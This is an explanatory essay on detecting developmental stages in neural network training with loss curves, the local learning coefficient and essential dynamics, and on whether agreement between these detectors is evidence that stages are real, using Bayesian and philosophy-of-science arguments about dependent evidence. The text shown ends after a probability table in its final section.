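# Agreement between training-stage detectors as evidence that developmental stages are real

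## How stages are detected, and the argument from agreement

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At each step, the training procedure measures the network's error on a batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. This procedure stays much the same throughout training, but the network often learns unevenly. One ability improves for a long stretch, then something changes and a different ability improves. Researchers call such a stretch a stage. They have several methods for detecting stages, and when two or three methods detect a change at the same step, researchers often cite the agreement as evidence that the stage is a fact about the network and not a product of the method.

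### Checkpoints, loss and stages

Researchers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, only at chosen training steps, often more frequently near the start, when the weights change fast. All the methods below work on checkpoints, so none can locate a change more precisely than the gap between two consecutive checkpoints.

The usual measure of error is the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss on each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Training loss is the average over the examples the network trains on, and test loss is the average over examples held back from training. Both are used to estimate the population loss, the average over everything the source of the data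 could produce, which no one can compute.

A small language model gives an example of stages. Early in training it learns word pairs, such as "York" after "New". Later it learns to copy from context. If a text contains the sequence A B C and then A B appears again, the model predicts C, even if that sequence never appeared in training. The components responsible, called induction heads, look back to the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, 2024) found this order in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with about three million weights.

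The post that accompanies their paper, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, defines a stage as a distinct period with its own patterns of change, organisation and function. It places the boundary at the end of a stage, when some structure or behaviour has finished forming. This definition implies that stages occur in order and that there are real boundaries between them, but the first can be true without the second. For example, a model might learn pairs before copying but shift gradually from one to the other over half the run. The order would then be real, but the boundary would be a convention, like a date chosen to separate childhood from adolescence. A method that returns a list of boundaries assumes that the boundaries are real as well as the order.

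### The loss curve

The detector that needs the least compute uses only the loss at each checkpoint and looks for a change in how the loss curve falls. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the loss curve the "crudest instrument" for detecting stages. The rule they describe, which goes back to Catherine Olsson and colleagues' 2022 work on induction heads, is to look for a bump in the curve, visible as a local peak in its derivative.

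A more formal rule fits straight lines. The analyst plots loss against the logarithm of the step, cuts the curve at some number of breakpoints, fits a line to each piece, and chooses the cuts that minimise

total squared error + penalty × number of breakpoints.

The penalty stops the procedure from putting a break at every checkpoint. Suppose the loss falls by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in steps up to step 1,000 and by 0.1 for each tenfold increase after that. One line fits badly and two lines meeting at step 1,000 fit exactly, so the procedure returns a boundary there unless the penalty is very large. Real curves bend more gently, so the number of breakpoints depends heavily on the penalty, and with a low enough penalty the procedure will split any smooth curve into pieces.

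The loss detector is also insensitive. If a new skill bears on one token in a hundred, and the loss on those tokens drops by 2 all at once, the average loss drops by only 0.02. A model that acquires many such skills at different times can have a smooth loss curve throughout, so Barez and colleagues warn that a flat derivative is not evidence that nothing happened. One finer measure is the in-context learning score, the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, which measures how much the model gains from having more text to look back on. It works only for someone who already knows which skill to look for. Another method fits a hidden Markov model (a statistical model that explains a series of measurements by jumps between a few unobserved states) to several training metrics at once and treats each jump as a possible stage boundary.

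### The local learning coefficient

The second detector, the local learning coefficient (LLC), measures how much room the weights at a checkpoint have to move before the loss gets noticeably worse. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour.

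Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the later version of the same paper, define it through volume. Take weights w* at which the loss is lowest within some small ball. Choose a small threshold ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by no more than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and it does so according to

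V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases. The exponent λ is the LLC.

Two toy losses, each with two weights, show what the exponent measures. For the loss w1² + w2², the weights with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so the exponent, and therefore the LLC, is 1. For the loss w1⁴ + w2⁴, each weight can range out to about the fourth root of ε, so the area is a constant times √ε and the LLC is 1/2. When ε falls by a factor of 100, the area of the disc also falls by a factor of 100, but the area around the quartic minimum falls only by a factor of 10. Mathematicians call the quartic minimum more degenerate. A lower LLC means a flatter minimum in the sense that the area shrinks more slowly as ε falls. Multiplying w1² by 100 makes the bowl steeper but does not change the exponent. In general, when the directions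 contribute separately, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the LLC, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and a direction that the network does not use adds nothing. People therefore also read the LLC as a rough count of the weights in effective use, and so as a measure of the model's complexity.

Nobody can compute that volume for three million weights. Hoogland and colleagues use an estimator due to Edmund Lau and co-authors, which needs only losses:

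LLC estimate = n · β · ( average loss near the checkpoint − loss at the checkpoint ), with β = 1/log n.

Here n is the number of training examples. The average runs over weights w drawn at random with probability proportional to

exp( −nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² ).

The first term in the exponent favours weights with low loss. The second keeps the draws close to the checkpoint w*, with a strength γ that the researcher sets.

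The difference of losses recovers the volume exponent λ because the average excess loss of the draws depends on λ. The density of draws at excess loss ε is proportional to the volume at that level, which scales as ε^(λ−1), times exp(−nβε). The mean of ε under that distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. The toy cases confirm this when γ is negligible. Each quadratic direction contributes an average excess of 1/(2nβ) and each quartic direction 1/(4nβ), which gives 1 and 1/2 for the two losses above. If much of the volume around the checkpoint has low loss, the average loss of the draws stays close to the checkpoint's loss and the estimate is small.

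To make the draws, researchers use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with noise added. Starting from the checkpoint, each step moves the weights by

−(η/2) · [ nβ · gradient of the loss on a small batch + γ · (w − w*) ] + Gaussian noise of variance η,

where η is the step size. For the two-layer language model Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 separate chains of 200 steps from each checkpoint, on batches of 100, and averaged the losses met on the way. They restarted the random number generator at every checkpoint, so that each estimate used the same noise and the same batches, because this gives a smoother curve over training.

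Practice departs from theory in two ways. With β = 1/log n, the product nβ for a million examples would be about 72,000, which forces tiny steps and long chains. Hoogland and colleagues recommend using the batch size m in place of n, which gives 100/log 100, or 21.7, for their language model. More seriously, the definition applies at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. A chain that starts there may find lower loss than it started with and return a negative estimate for a quantity that is always positive. A strong enough γ prevents this, and the later version of the paper reports stable estimates throughout training. Still, Hoogland and colleagues admit in the first version that their method goes beyond what its theoretical foundations justify. It remains an open question what the curve measures away from a minimum, even if it is useful as a detector.

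To turn the curve into boundaries, the researchers smooth the estimates with a Gaussian process (a flexible way of drawing a smooth curve through noisy points), compute the slope with respect to the logarithm of the step, and mark a boundary wherever the slope reaches zero. The slope must cross zero where the LLC turns from rising to falling. Where the LLC rises, pauses and rises again, the slope may only dip, so the procedure also accepts a local minimum of the absolute slope if it lies below a chosen tolerance. The logarithm matters only in this second case. The slope in log time equals the slope in ordinary time multiplied by the step number, so both are zero at a true turning point, but their dips can fall at different steps and pass or fail the tolerance differently. Hoogland and colleagues note that the result is sensitive to the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time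 axis and the tolerance. Once someone has chosen these, the procedure places the boundaries automatically.

The reason for looking at plateaus, and not for example at the steepest points, comes from a result about Bayesian learning. The theory ranks regions of weight space by a quantity, the free energy, that is approximately

n · loss + LLC · log n,

and a Bayesian learner concentrates on the region where this is lowest. Compare a simple region with loss 1.00 and LLC 10 with a complex one that has loss 0.99 and LLC 15. With few examples the simple region wins. The complex one overtakes it when 0.01 · n exceeds 5 · log n, which happens a little above n = 4,000, and the learner then shifts from one to the other quite suddenly. On this picture the model rests, changes, and rests again. The rests are the plateaus and each change between them is a stage, with a rising LLC if the model becomes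 more complex and a falling one if it becomes simpler. Gradient training is not Bayesian inference, however, and Hoogland and colleagues offer the connection as an analogy that still needs explaining.

### Essential dynamics

The third detector uses the model's outputs, not its weights. The researcher runs every checkpoint on the same n inputs. If the model gives m numbers for each input, a checkpoint yields a column of m × n numbers, and the columns form a matrix. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which the columns vary most. Keeping the top three directions makes each checkpoint a point in three-dimensional space, and joining the points in training order and smoothing the result gives a curve. The method is called essential dynamics, a name borrowed from the study of protein motion. In both networks that Hoogland and colleagues examined, the top three components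 together accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the outputs.

To find stage boundaries, the researcher plots this curve in two dimensions for each pair of components and looks for cusps and vertices. At a cusp, the first and second derivatives of the plotted curve both vanish, and the curve may turn sharply. At a vertex, the curve briefly moves as if it were orbiting a fixed point. For example, the parabola (t, 1 − t²) has a vertex at t = 0 because its squared distance from the point (0, 1/2) is 1/4 + t⁴, which hardly changes near t = 0. A form is a step at which every pairwise plot shows a cusp or a vertex, and the cusp points and orbit centres are all consistent with a single point in the three-dimensional space. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* counts only the turning points that recur across the plots, because any one plot can have a turning point by accident of the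 projection, and even a random walk produces curves of similar shape.

A curve that met the condition exactly in all three plots would have to stop completely. If the squared distance from the fixed point holds steady to the third derivative in every plot, it must also hold steady along each of the three axes separately. Along an axis where the curve sits away from the fixed point, that is possible only if the curve has stopped moving. Along an axis where the two coincide, the second derivative forces the speed to zero. Hoogland and colleagues saw such stops only in some of the flat projections and never in the curve as a whole, so the forms they report must satisfy the condition approximately. They looked for sharp points and for places where the best-fitting circles to the curve bunch together. Another team could copy the explicit tolerance in the LLC procedure, but identifying forms depends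 a good deal on the judgement of whoever reads the plots.

### The argument from agreement

The three detectors do not have equal standing in the original work. Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to propose boundaries and then checked whether a form lay nearby. Where it did, they took it as "further evidence for the correctness of the boundary". They also matched the stages to separate measurements of what the model could do and how its parts had changed, and the later version of the paper relies on those measurements and leaves essential dynamics out of its main text. The inference from agreement is easy to state without reference to any one experiment. Call it the triangulation argument:

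1. The loss curve, the LLC and essential dynamics measure different properties of a training run, and each has its own rule for placing boundaries.
2. In a given run, two or more of these detectors place a boundary at about the same step.
3. If a stage began or ended at that step, such agreement would be likely.
4. If no stage began or ended there, such agreement would be unlikely, because the false alarms of different detectors would fall at different steps.
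5. Therefore the agreement is strong evidence that a stage begins or ends at that step.

The word "about" in premise 2 leaves open how close two boundaries must be to count as a match, and whether to measure that distance in steps or in log time. Boundaries at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are a thousand steps apart, and those at 100,000 and 110,000 are ten thousand apart, but in log time the first pair is roughly seven times as far apart. Someone who chooses the width of a match after seeing the boundaries can make agreement more or less common at will.

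Premise 3 is doubtful for the loss. Hoogland and colleagues hold that many stages do not show in the loss at all. If they are right, the loss detector will often miss a real boundary, so its failure to find one is weak evidence against a boundary, and agreement will usually be between the LLC and essential dynamics alone. Those two can also miss boundaries. In the 2024 experiments, some LLC boundaries had no form near them in the essential dynamics.

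Most of the dispute concerns premise 4. The detectors are not independent enough to make it safe, since all three start from the same checkpoints, and anything that disturbs the checkpoints could disturb more than one signal at the same step. The chance of accidental agreement also depends on how many boundaries each detector returns. Two detectors that each mark twenty steps in a short run will agree somewhere regardless of what the network is doing.

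### What "real" may mean

Even if every premise held, the conclusion would be ambiguous, because people who call a stage real may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the signal really changes there. An LLC plateau could be an artifact of noisy estimates or heavy smoothing, so someone who doubts it can save more checkpoints, run new random chains and check whether the plateau is still there. If it is, the plateau is real in this sense, but that doesn't show what the network is doing.

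A stronger claim is that the model's computation reorganises at that step, with a new mechanism forming or an old one disappearing. A change in a signal is weak evidence for this on its own because, as Barez and colleagues stress, behaviour and internals need not change together. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, the circuit that solves the task grows gradually while accuracy on new problems stays near chance, before jumping. They also describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads (the components of a transformer that move information between positions) drift slowly towards copying from context, and the sharp change appears only in their sum. A boundary drawn at the jump would correctly mark the change in the signal but mislead about the mechanism.

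Finally, people may mean that the same stages appear in the same order, at roughly the same steps, when the network is retrained from different random starting weights. Hoogland and colleagues report similar divisions across runs with different seeds. A recurring division need not reflect a reorganisation, though. If the training schedule reduces the size of the weight updates at step 10,000 in every run, every run may show a change at that step because of the schedule. Conversely, an accident of initialisation might cause a network to reorganise abruptly in one run and no other.

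Agreement between detectors on a single run is most directly evidence that a signal changes. It is evidence of reorganisation only if we also make an assumption about what would cause all the signals to change, and it cannot show recurrence, which requires more runs.

The triangulation argument treats agreement as strong evidence because it assumes that the detectors' false alarms would fall at different steps. There are two main alternatives to this view. On one, extra detectors add little to the first, because detectors working from the same checkpoints tend to be right and wrong together. On the other, the test is not whether the detectors are independent but whether their agreement rules out specific explanations that don't involve a stage, such as a change in the training schedule or an effect of smoothing.

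## The case that dependent detectors add little evidence

A reader can doubt the triangulation argument without doubting that stages exist. If whatever causes one detector to mark a false boundary tends to make the others mark one at the same step, three detectors that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

No machine-learning author seems to have defended this objection in full, so the case for it has to draw on philosophers who study evidence, decision analysts, and caveats in the stage papers. Hoogland and colleagues justify their method empirically and offer only a working hypothesis about why it succeeds. They suggest that at a boundary, parts of the model are at critical points of the loss (points where the gradient is zero) for parts of the data, although the model as a whole is not. Until someone turns that into a theory, nobody can derive how often an LLC plateau would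 appear where no stage ends, or how often a form would appear beside such a plateau. The strength of the agreement as evidence depends on both rates.

### Conditional independence

It is no objection that the detectors are correlated. If a stage ends at step 6,500 and every detector responds to such endings, they will all fire near step 6,500, so a real stage is itself a common cause of their agreement. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, gave this idea its usual form in a book published in 1956. Suppose that two events A and B occur together more often than chance would allow, and that neither causes the other. Reichenbach held that some earlier event C then causes both, and that C satisfies four conditions:

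P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | C)

P(A and B | no C) = P(A | no C) · P(B | no C)

P(A | C) > P(A | no C)

P(B | C) > P(B | no C)

The first two lines state conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether C happened, learning about A gives no further information about B. The other two require that C make each effect more likely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives Reichenbach's example of two actors who usually eat together. On 10% of nights the food is tainted, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8. On other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights, and if the illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights. Both are actually ill on 7.3%. The food accounts for the whole excess, since the probability that both are ill is 0.8 × 0.8 on tainted nights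 and 0.1 × 0.1 on the others. When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.064/0.073, or 88%.

That 88% depends heavily on the second condition. Suppose the actors also share a draughty coach, which doesn't make either of them ill more often but makes their illnesses coincide more often, so that when the food is good, both are ill 4% of the time instead of 1%. If both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is then only 64%. According to the encyclopedia, when two events have two common causes, we should expect them to remain correlated after we condition on only one of those causes. For the detectors, the tainted food corresponds to a real stage, and the coach corresponds to anything else that moves several signals at the same step, such as a change in the training schedule.

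Finding a condition that removes a correlation does not identify the correlation's cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* notes that an event can satisfy Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause. Even in the original theatre example, where the common cause is known to be bad food, both actors sometimes fall ill on a night when the food is good. The principle concerns correlations over many nights and doesn't settle what happened on any one of them. The triangulation argument is about one step in one run, so it needs the actual probabilities as well as the principle.

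The American philosopher Wesley Salmon relied on the same idea in arguing for scientific realism, the view that successful science gives us reason to believe in things nobody can observe directly. In *Common Cause Explanation*, Elliott Sober describes the intuition that Salmon and Reichenbach tried to make precise, that we should look for a common cause of matching events before attributing the match to coincidence. In one of Salmon's examples, several witnesses agree about a man seen near a crime and the licence plate of his cab. Salmon thought their agreement would be strong evidence even if none of them was particularly reliable.

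The example is persuasive because a licence plate has so many possible values. Six characters, each a letter or a digit, allow about 2.2 billion plates, so two witnesses who guess at random will almost never name the same one. But the philosopher Robert Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, imagines a plate that the driver can switch to display false characters. The witnesses all read the plate correctly and agree, but they are wrong about the cab's real number. The detail in their testimony rules out coincidence but not a shared deception. Similarly, when two detectors place a boundary within a few steps of each other in a long run, their agreement is probably not due to chance, but the common cause may be something other than a stage.

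Philosophers have argued over a similar inference in the history of physics. The physicist Jean Perrin described thirteen procedures for determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. According to *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories* (2020), he is widely credited with the conclusive argument for atoms, though philosophers disagree about that argument. Realists find it hard to see how so many methods could give the same number if there were no molecules to count. Bas van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, replies that this interpretation distorts Perrin's work. Perrin assumed throughout that molecules are perfectly hard and elastic spheres, which research had already put in doubt. More generally, a measurement of a quantity such as molecular mass is a calculation that uses the theory. Van Fraassen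 therefore treats agreement between methods as a standard that any good theory must meet, and treats the further inference that the theory is true as a separate matter.

Perrin's methods relied on a shared theory, so an error in it could have affected them all. But they drew on different physical phenomena, and a fault in one experiment had no obvious way of affecting the others. The stage detectors all use the same set of checkpoints, so a fault there could affect every detector. Perrin's success therefore lends them less support than it may seem to.

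### What shared false alarms do to the odds

Suppose each of three detectors fires with probability 0.8 at a real boundary and 0.2 at a step without one. Suppose also that the prior probability of a boundary at the step in question is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If one detector fires, the odds rise by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the probability of a boundary becomes 50%. If all three fire and are conditionally independent, the odds rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the probability becomes 94%.

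Now let the second and third detectors copy the first with probability 0.1 and otherwise work independently. Where there is no boundary, the probability that all three fire is

0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0072 + 0.02 = 0.0272,

compared with 0.008 under independence. Where there is a boundary it is

0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.5408,

compared with 0.512. The ratio of the two is about 20, less than a third of the independent figure.

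| Second and third detectors | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| always independent | 64 | 94% |
| copy with probability 0.1 | 20 | 83% |
| copy with probability 0.5 | 6.3 | 61% |
| always copy | 4 | 50% |
| copy with probability 0.1, only where there is no boundary | 19 | 82% |
| copy with probability 0.1, only at real boundaries | 68 | 94% |

In the last two rows, copying at real boundaries slightly strengthens the evidence, because it makes unanimous detection a little more likely. Copying where there is no boundary more than triples the rate of unanimous false alarms, which accounts for nearly all the loss of evidence. The triangulation argument is therefore very sensitive to shared false alarms, but not to shared correct detections.

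Testing the detectors one at a time would not reveal the copying, because a copy of the first detector has the same error rates as the first. Each detector still fires at 80% of real boundaries and 20% of other steps. Counting how often all three agree would help little. If 20% of the steps examined contain real boundaries, independent detectors will all fire at 10.9% of steps, and detectors that copy only where there is no boundary will all fire at 12.4%. Seeing the difference clearly requires knowing which steps contain no boundary.

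"Copying" stands for any process that makes the detectors fire or stay silent together. Someone who already knows where the LLC plateaus are could literally copy them when reading the essential-dynamics plots, by seeing a sharp turn where they expect one. An artefact in the checkpoints can also make the detectors agree.

The model also implies a limit on how much evidence agreement can provide. Let s be the probability that a shared fault makes every detector fire at a step with no boundary. All the detectors then fire at such a step with probability at least s, and at a real boundary with probability at most 1, so their agreement can multiply the odds of a boundary by at most 1/s. In the 10% example, s is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the limit is 50. A researcher who wants a factor of 100 from agreement has to show that shared false alarms happen at no more than one in a hundred steps without a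 boundary, however many detectors there are.

Adding detectors may even weaken the evidence. If the chance of copying is 10% in both cases, four unanimous detectors multiply the odds by 21, but ten multiply them by only 9. Ten independent detectors with an 80% success rate would all fire at a real boundary only about one time in nine, so if all ten fire, copying becomes the more likely explanation, and ten copies provide no more evidence than one detector. Hudson cites a related result about voting by the theorists Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who showed that large groups can be less reliable than single individuals when common causes influence the voters.

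When detectors miss the same boundaries, their silence is also weaker evidence that no stage ended. Silence from three independent detectors divides the odds of a boundary by 64. If the detectors copy one another 10% of the time at real boundaries, it divides the odds by only 19.

### Detectors that may be unreliable

So far each detector has had fixed error rates. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann instead model uncertainty about whether a source is reliable at all, and they concluded that varied evidence sometimes confirms a hypothesis less than evidence from a single source. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) simplifies their model. With probability p a source is reliable, and its report is positive exactly when the hypothesis is true. Otherwise its report is positive with probability a, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The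 detectors in the example above fit this model with p = 0.6 and a = 0.5. They fire at a real boundary with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and elsewhere with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Two sources are independent, in this model, if the reliability of one has no bearing on the reliability of the other. Claveau classes this as a case of the conjunctive fork, the common-cause structure that Sober discussed in a 1989 paper on independent evidence. In the opposite case the sources share their reliability, so that both are reliable or neither is. Two positive reports multiply the odds by

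independent reliability: [ (p + (1−p)a) / ((1−p)a) ]²

shared reliability: (p + (1−p)a²) / ((1−p)a²)

For p = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 16 for independent sources and 7 for sources with shared reliability, so independence gives stronger evidence, as most people would expect. For p = 0.2 and a = 0.2, the ratios are 5.1 and 7.3, so shared reliability gives stronger evidence. This happens whenever (1−p)(1−a) is greater than one half, that is, when the sources are probably unreliable and an unreliable source seldom gives a positive report. A second positive report then adds evidence mainly by making it more likely that the sources are reliable, since two unreliable sources would rarely both give positive reports.

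Claveau objects that this depends on an odd picture of unreliability. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, two sources that share a fault still report at random and independently, like separate coin tosses, so their reports can differ. Real faults are usually systematic. If I run the same command twice on the same data, I get the same correlation coefficient, and if a hidden third factor makes the first result misleading, it makes the second misleading in the same way. Claveau therefore replaces the coin tosses with a fixed bias, shared by both sources, towards either a positive or a negative report. The second report then always agrees with the first, so it adds no evidence. Two positive reports give a factor of 4 in the first numerical case and 2.25 in the second, the same as one report gives.

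Both models apply to some cases in stage detection. An analyst who repeats the LLC estimate with new random draws and finds the plateau again gains evidence that it is not sampling noise, as Bovens and Hartmann's model implies, because noise would seldom produce the same plateau twice. If excessive smoothing of the curve creates the plateau, it will appear every time, and Claveau's model applies. Most disputed cases of agreement between detectors are of the second kind, because the concern is a lasting feature of the checkpoints or the analysis, which new random draws would not remove.

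Few pairs of sources are wholly independent or wholly dependent. Claveau's example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same beam from the CERN laboratory but its own detector. A fault in the beam would have misled both groups, but the fault was in OPERA's equipment, so ICARUS could expose it. How much the shared beam mattered depended on where the error was likely to be, and the same is true when training-stage detectors share checkpoints. For the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, the main question is which particular errors a new method could expose.

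Claveau represents partial dependence with a number d that runs from 0, where the sources always share their state, to 1, where they are fully independent. The probability that both are reliable is p^(1+d), and the probability that both are biased towards a positive report is ((1−p)a)^(1+d). For two detectors like those above, two positive reports always provide more evidence as d increases, multiplying the odds by 4 when d = 0, by 7.7 when d = 0.5 and by 16 when d = 1.

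There are exceptions, but only when the sources are very poor. Claveau finds that more independence can reduce confirmation only if p is below about 0.18, meaning the analyst thinks each source is more than about 82% likely to be unreliable. With p = 0.05 and a = 0.9, for example, two positive reports multiply the odds by 1.06 when d = 0, by 1.05 when d = 0.3 and by 1.12 when d = 1. The second report slightly strengthens the suspicion that both sources are biased towards saying yes. But an analyst who trusted the detectors so little would have no reason to use them, so I would not use this result to defend dependent detectors. Claveau himself suggests a similar reading, as a warning about extremely weak sources.

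Hudson draws a more radical conclusion, that agreement between methods has no special value and that what counts is the quality of each method. One of his arguments is that conditional independence is too easy to obtain. If we assume that a claim is true, a trivially altered repetition of an experiment is independent of the original, so by repeating it often enough we could push our confidence as high as the evidence allows. I think this gets the probabilities wrong. Two runs of one biased instrument remain correlated after we fix whether the claim is true, because they share the bias. They are therefore not conditionally independent, and the formula that multiplies by 4 each time doesn't apply to them. Hudson himself traces the trouble to common causes unrelated to the truth of the claim, and the copying example makes that diagnosis exact. His argument is a good reason to check for conditional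 independence, but a weaker reason to give up on agreement altogether.

### Agreement about the date of a boundary

The calculations above concern whether a boundary exists. Detectors also estimate when it occurred, and for those estimates dependence means that the size and direction of the detectors' errors are related. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of sources whose estimates have correlated errors carries as much information as some smaller number of independent sources.

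The simplest case has n estimates, each with the same typical error σ, and the same correlation r between the errors of any two. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) · (1 + (n−1)r).

A set of k independent estimates would have variance σ²/k, and setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates,

k = n / (1 + (n−1)r).

Three detectors whose errors correlate at r = 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent detectors, and at r = 0.9 they are worth 1.07. As more detectors are added, their combined worth approaches 1/r independent detectors, so no number of detectors correlated at 0.5 is worth more than two independent ones. If each detector is typically wrong by 1,000 steps, the average of three is typically wrong by 577 steps when their errors are independent, 816 steps at r = 0.5, and 966 steps at r = 0.9.

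Correlated errors also bring the estimated dates closer together without making them more accurate. The typical gap between two estimates is σ√(2(1−r)). With σ at 1,000 steps, two independent detectors typically land about 1,400 steps apart, and two with r = 0.9 land about 450 steps apart. The average of the second pair is still typically wrong by about 975 steps, because the correlation that narrows the gap also limits how much averaging reduces the error.

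In the language model from Hoogland and colleagues' first paper, the LLC curve had a boundary at step 6,500 and the nearest form was at about step 7,000. If both detectors were estimating the same event and their errors were independent, a gap of 500 steps would suggest a typical error of about 350 steps each. If their errors correlated at 0.9, the same gap would suggest about 1,100. One pair of dates isn't enough to tell these cases apart, and both figures assume there is no fixed lag between the two signals.

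This formula gives the wrong answer to the earlier question of how strongly agreement supports the existence of a boundary. In the copying model, the correlation between the false alarms of any two detectors equals the probability of copying. Putting r = 0.1 into the formula gives 2.5 effective detectors, and raising 4 to the power 2.5 gives a factor of 32, but the correct factor is 20. At a copying probability of 0.5, the same method gives 8, but the correct factor is 6.3. The effective number measures how precisely the detectors date a boundary that we already believe exists. The evidence that a boundary exists depends on how often all the detectors fire for the same wrong reason. This is rare, and an average correlation is a poor measure of how often it happens.

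The published stages are evidence against the extreme version of the objection, in which the detectors always copy one another. The LLC marked four boundaries before the end of the language model's training, at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues found forms in the essential dynamics near steps 6,500 and 17,000 but not near the other two. Detectors that always copied one another could not have disagreed like this, so the probability of copying is below 1. But the disagreement at step 900 shows only that no copying took place there. The LLC and the essential dynamics may have agreed at step 6,500 because a stage ended there or because something else moved both.

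## The case that ruling out rival explanations matters more than independence

The LLC and the essential dynamics might both have changed near step 6,500 because of something other than a stage, such as a cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) or a change in the training data. Some philosophers think the evidence should be judged against one such rival explanation at a time. On their view, agreement supports a stage when the second detector would probably have disagreed if a given rival explanation had been true, even if the two detectors are heavily dependent in other ways.

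### Why a near-copy of an experiment can be good evidence

Schupbach gives the fullest version of this view in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, where he develops it from the history of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He thought the motion might be peculiar to the plant he was using, so he tried pollen from other plants, and their grains moved too. To test whether a vital force in living matter was responsible, he tried powdered minerals, and they also moved. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. Perrin concluded that the motion must come from inside the liquid.

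These experiments were far from independent. Two tests with different pollens used the same liquid and suspended the grains in the same way, so evidence that one test was misleading should have made people trust the other much less. The tests were not conditionally independent either, because if Perrin was wrong and something in pollen caused the motion, seeing it in one pollen would make it more likely in the next. But testing a second pollen was useful because it ruled out the idea that only the first plant's grains move. An experiment that used the same pollen but differed in twenty other ways could not have ruled that out.

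Schupbach says a new method explanatorily discriminates between a hypothesis H and a rival H′ when H would strongly explain a positive result and H′ would strongly explain a negative one. He counts a set of methods as diverse if they can be ordered so that each discriminates between H and some rival that the earlier methods did not rule out. Whether two methods are diverse therefore depends on the list of rivals as well as on the methods.

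To make "strongly explain" precise he uses a measure that he developed with Jan Sprenger:

power of h over e = [ P(h | e) − P(h | not e) ] / [ P(h | e) + P(h | not e) ].

It runs from −1 to 1. A new method discriminates if, given the earlier results, the power of H over a positive result and the power of H′ over a negative result are both close to 1. Schupbach proves that a positive result is then almost certain under H and almost impossible under H′. Let h and c be the probabilities, before the new result, of H and of everything other than H and H′, which he calls the catch-all. Let q be the probability of a positive result if the catch-all is true. His equation then reduces to

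P(H after a positive result) ≈ h / (h + c·q).

Suppose that a stage and a learning-rate cut each have probability 40%, and that all other explanations together have 20%. A new detector then fires. If it always fires when there is a stage, never fires for a cut, and fires half the time under the other explanations, the probability of a stage rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Real rival explanations seldom make agreement impossible, though. If a rival produces agreement half as often as a stage does, agreement only halves its odds relative to the stage.

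### When agreement makes a stage less likely

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two meanings of independent evidence. Methods are ontically independent when they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, as light and electron microscopes do. Conditional probabilistic independence amounts to Reichenbach's four conditions, with the hypothesis in place of the common cause. Many arguments for the reality of unobservable things appeal to ontic independence, but Stegenga and Menon show that it is not enough.

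In their example, half of the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each among the others. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. The detective could not have predicted this from any facts about the laboratory tests for hair and blood.

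The same thing could happen with training signals. Suppose that an analyst who has not looked at the training log assigns the following probabilities for some step:

| What happened | Probability beforehand | Loss curve bends | LLC has a plateau | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stage ended | 30% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Someone cut the learning rate | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 60% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

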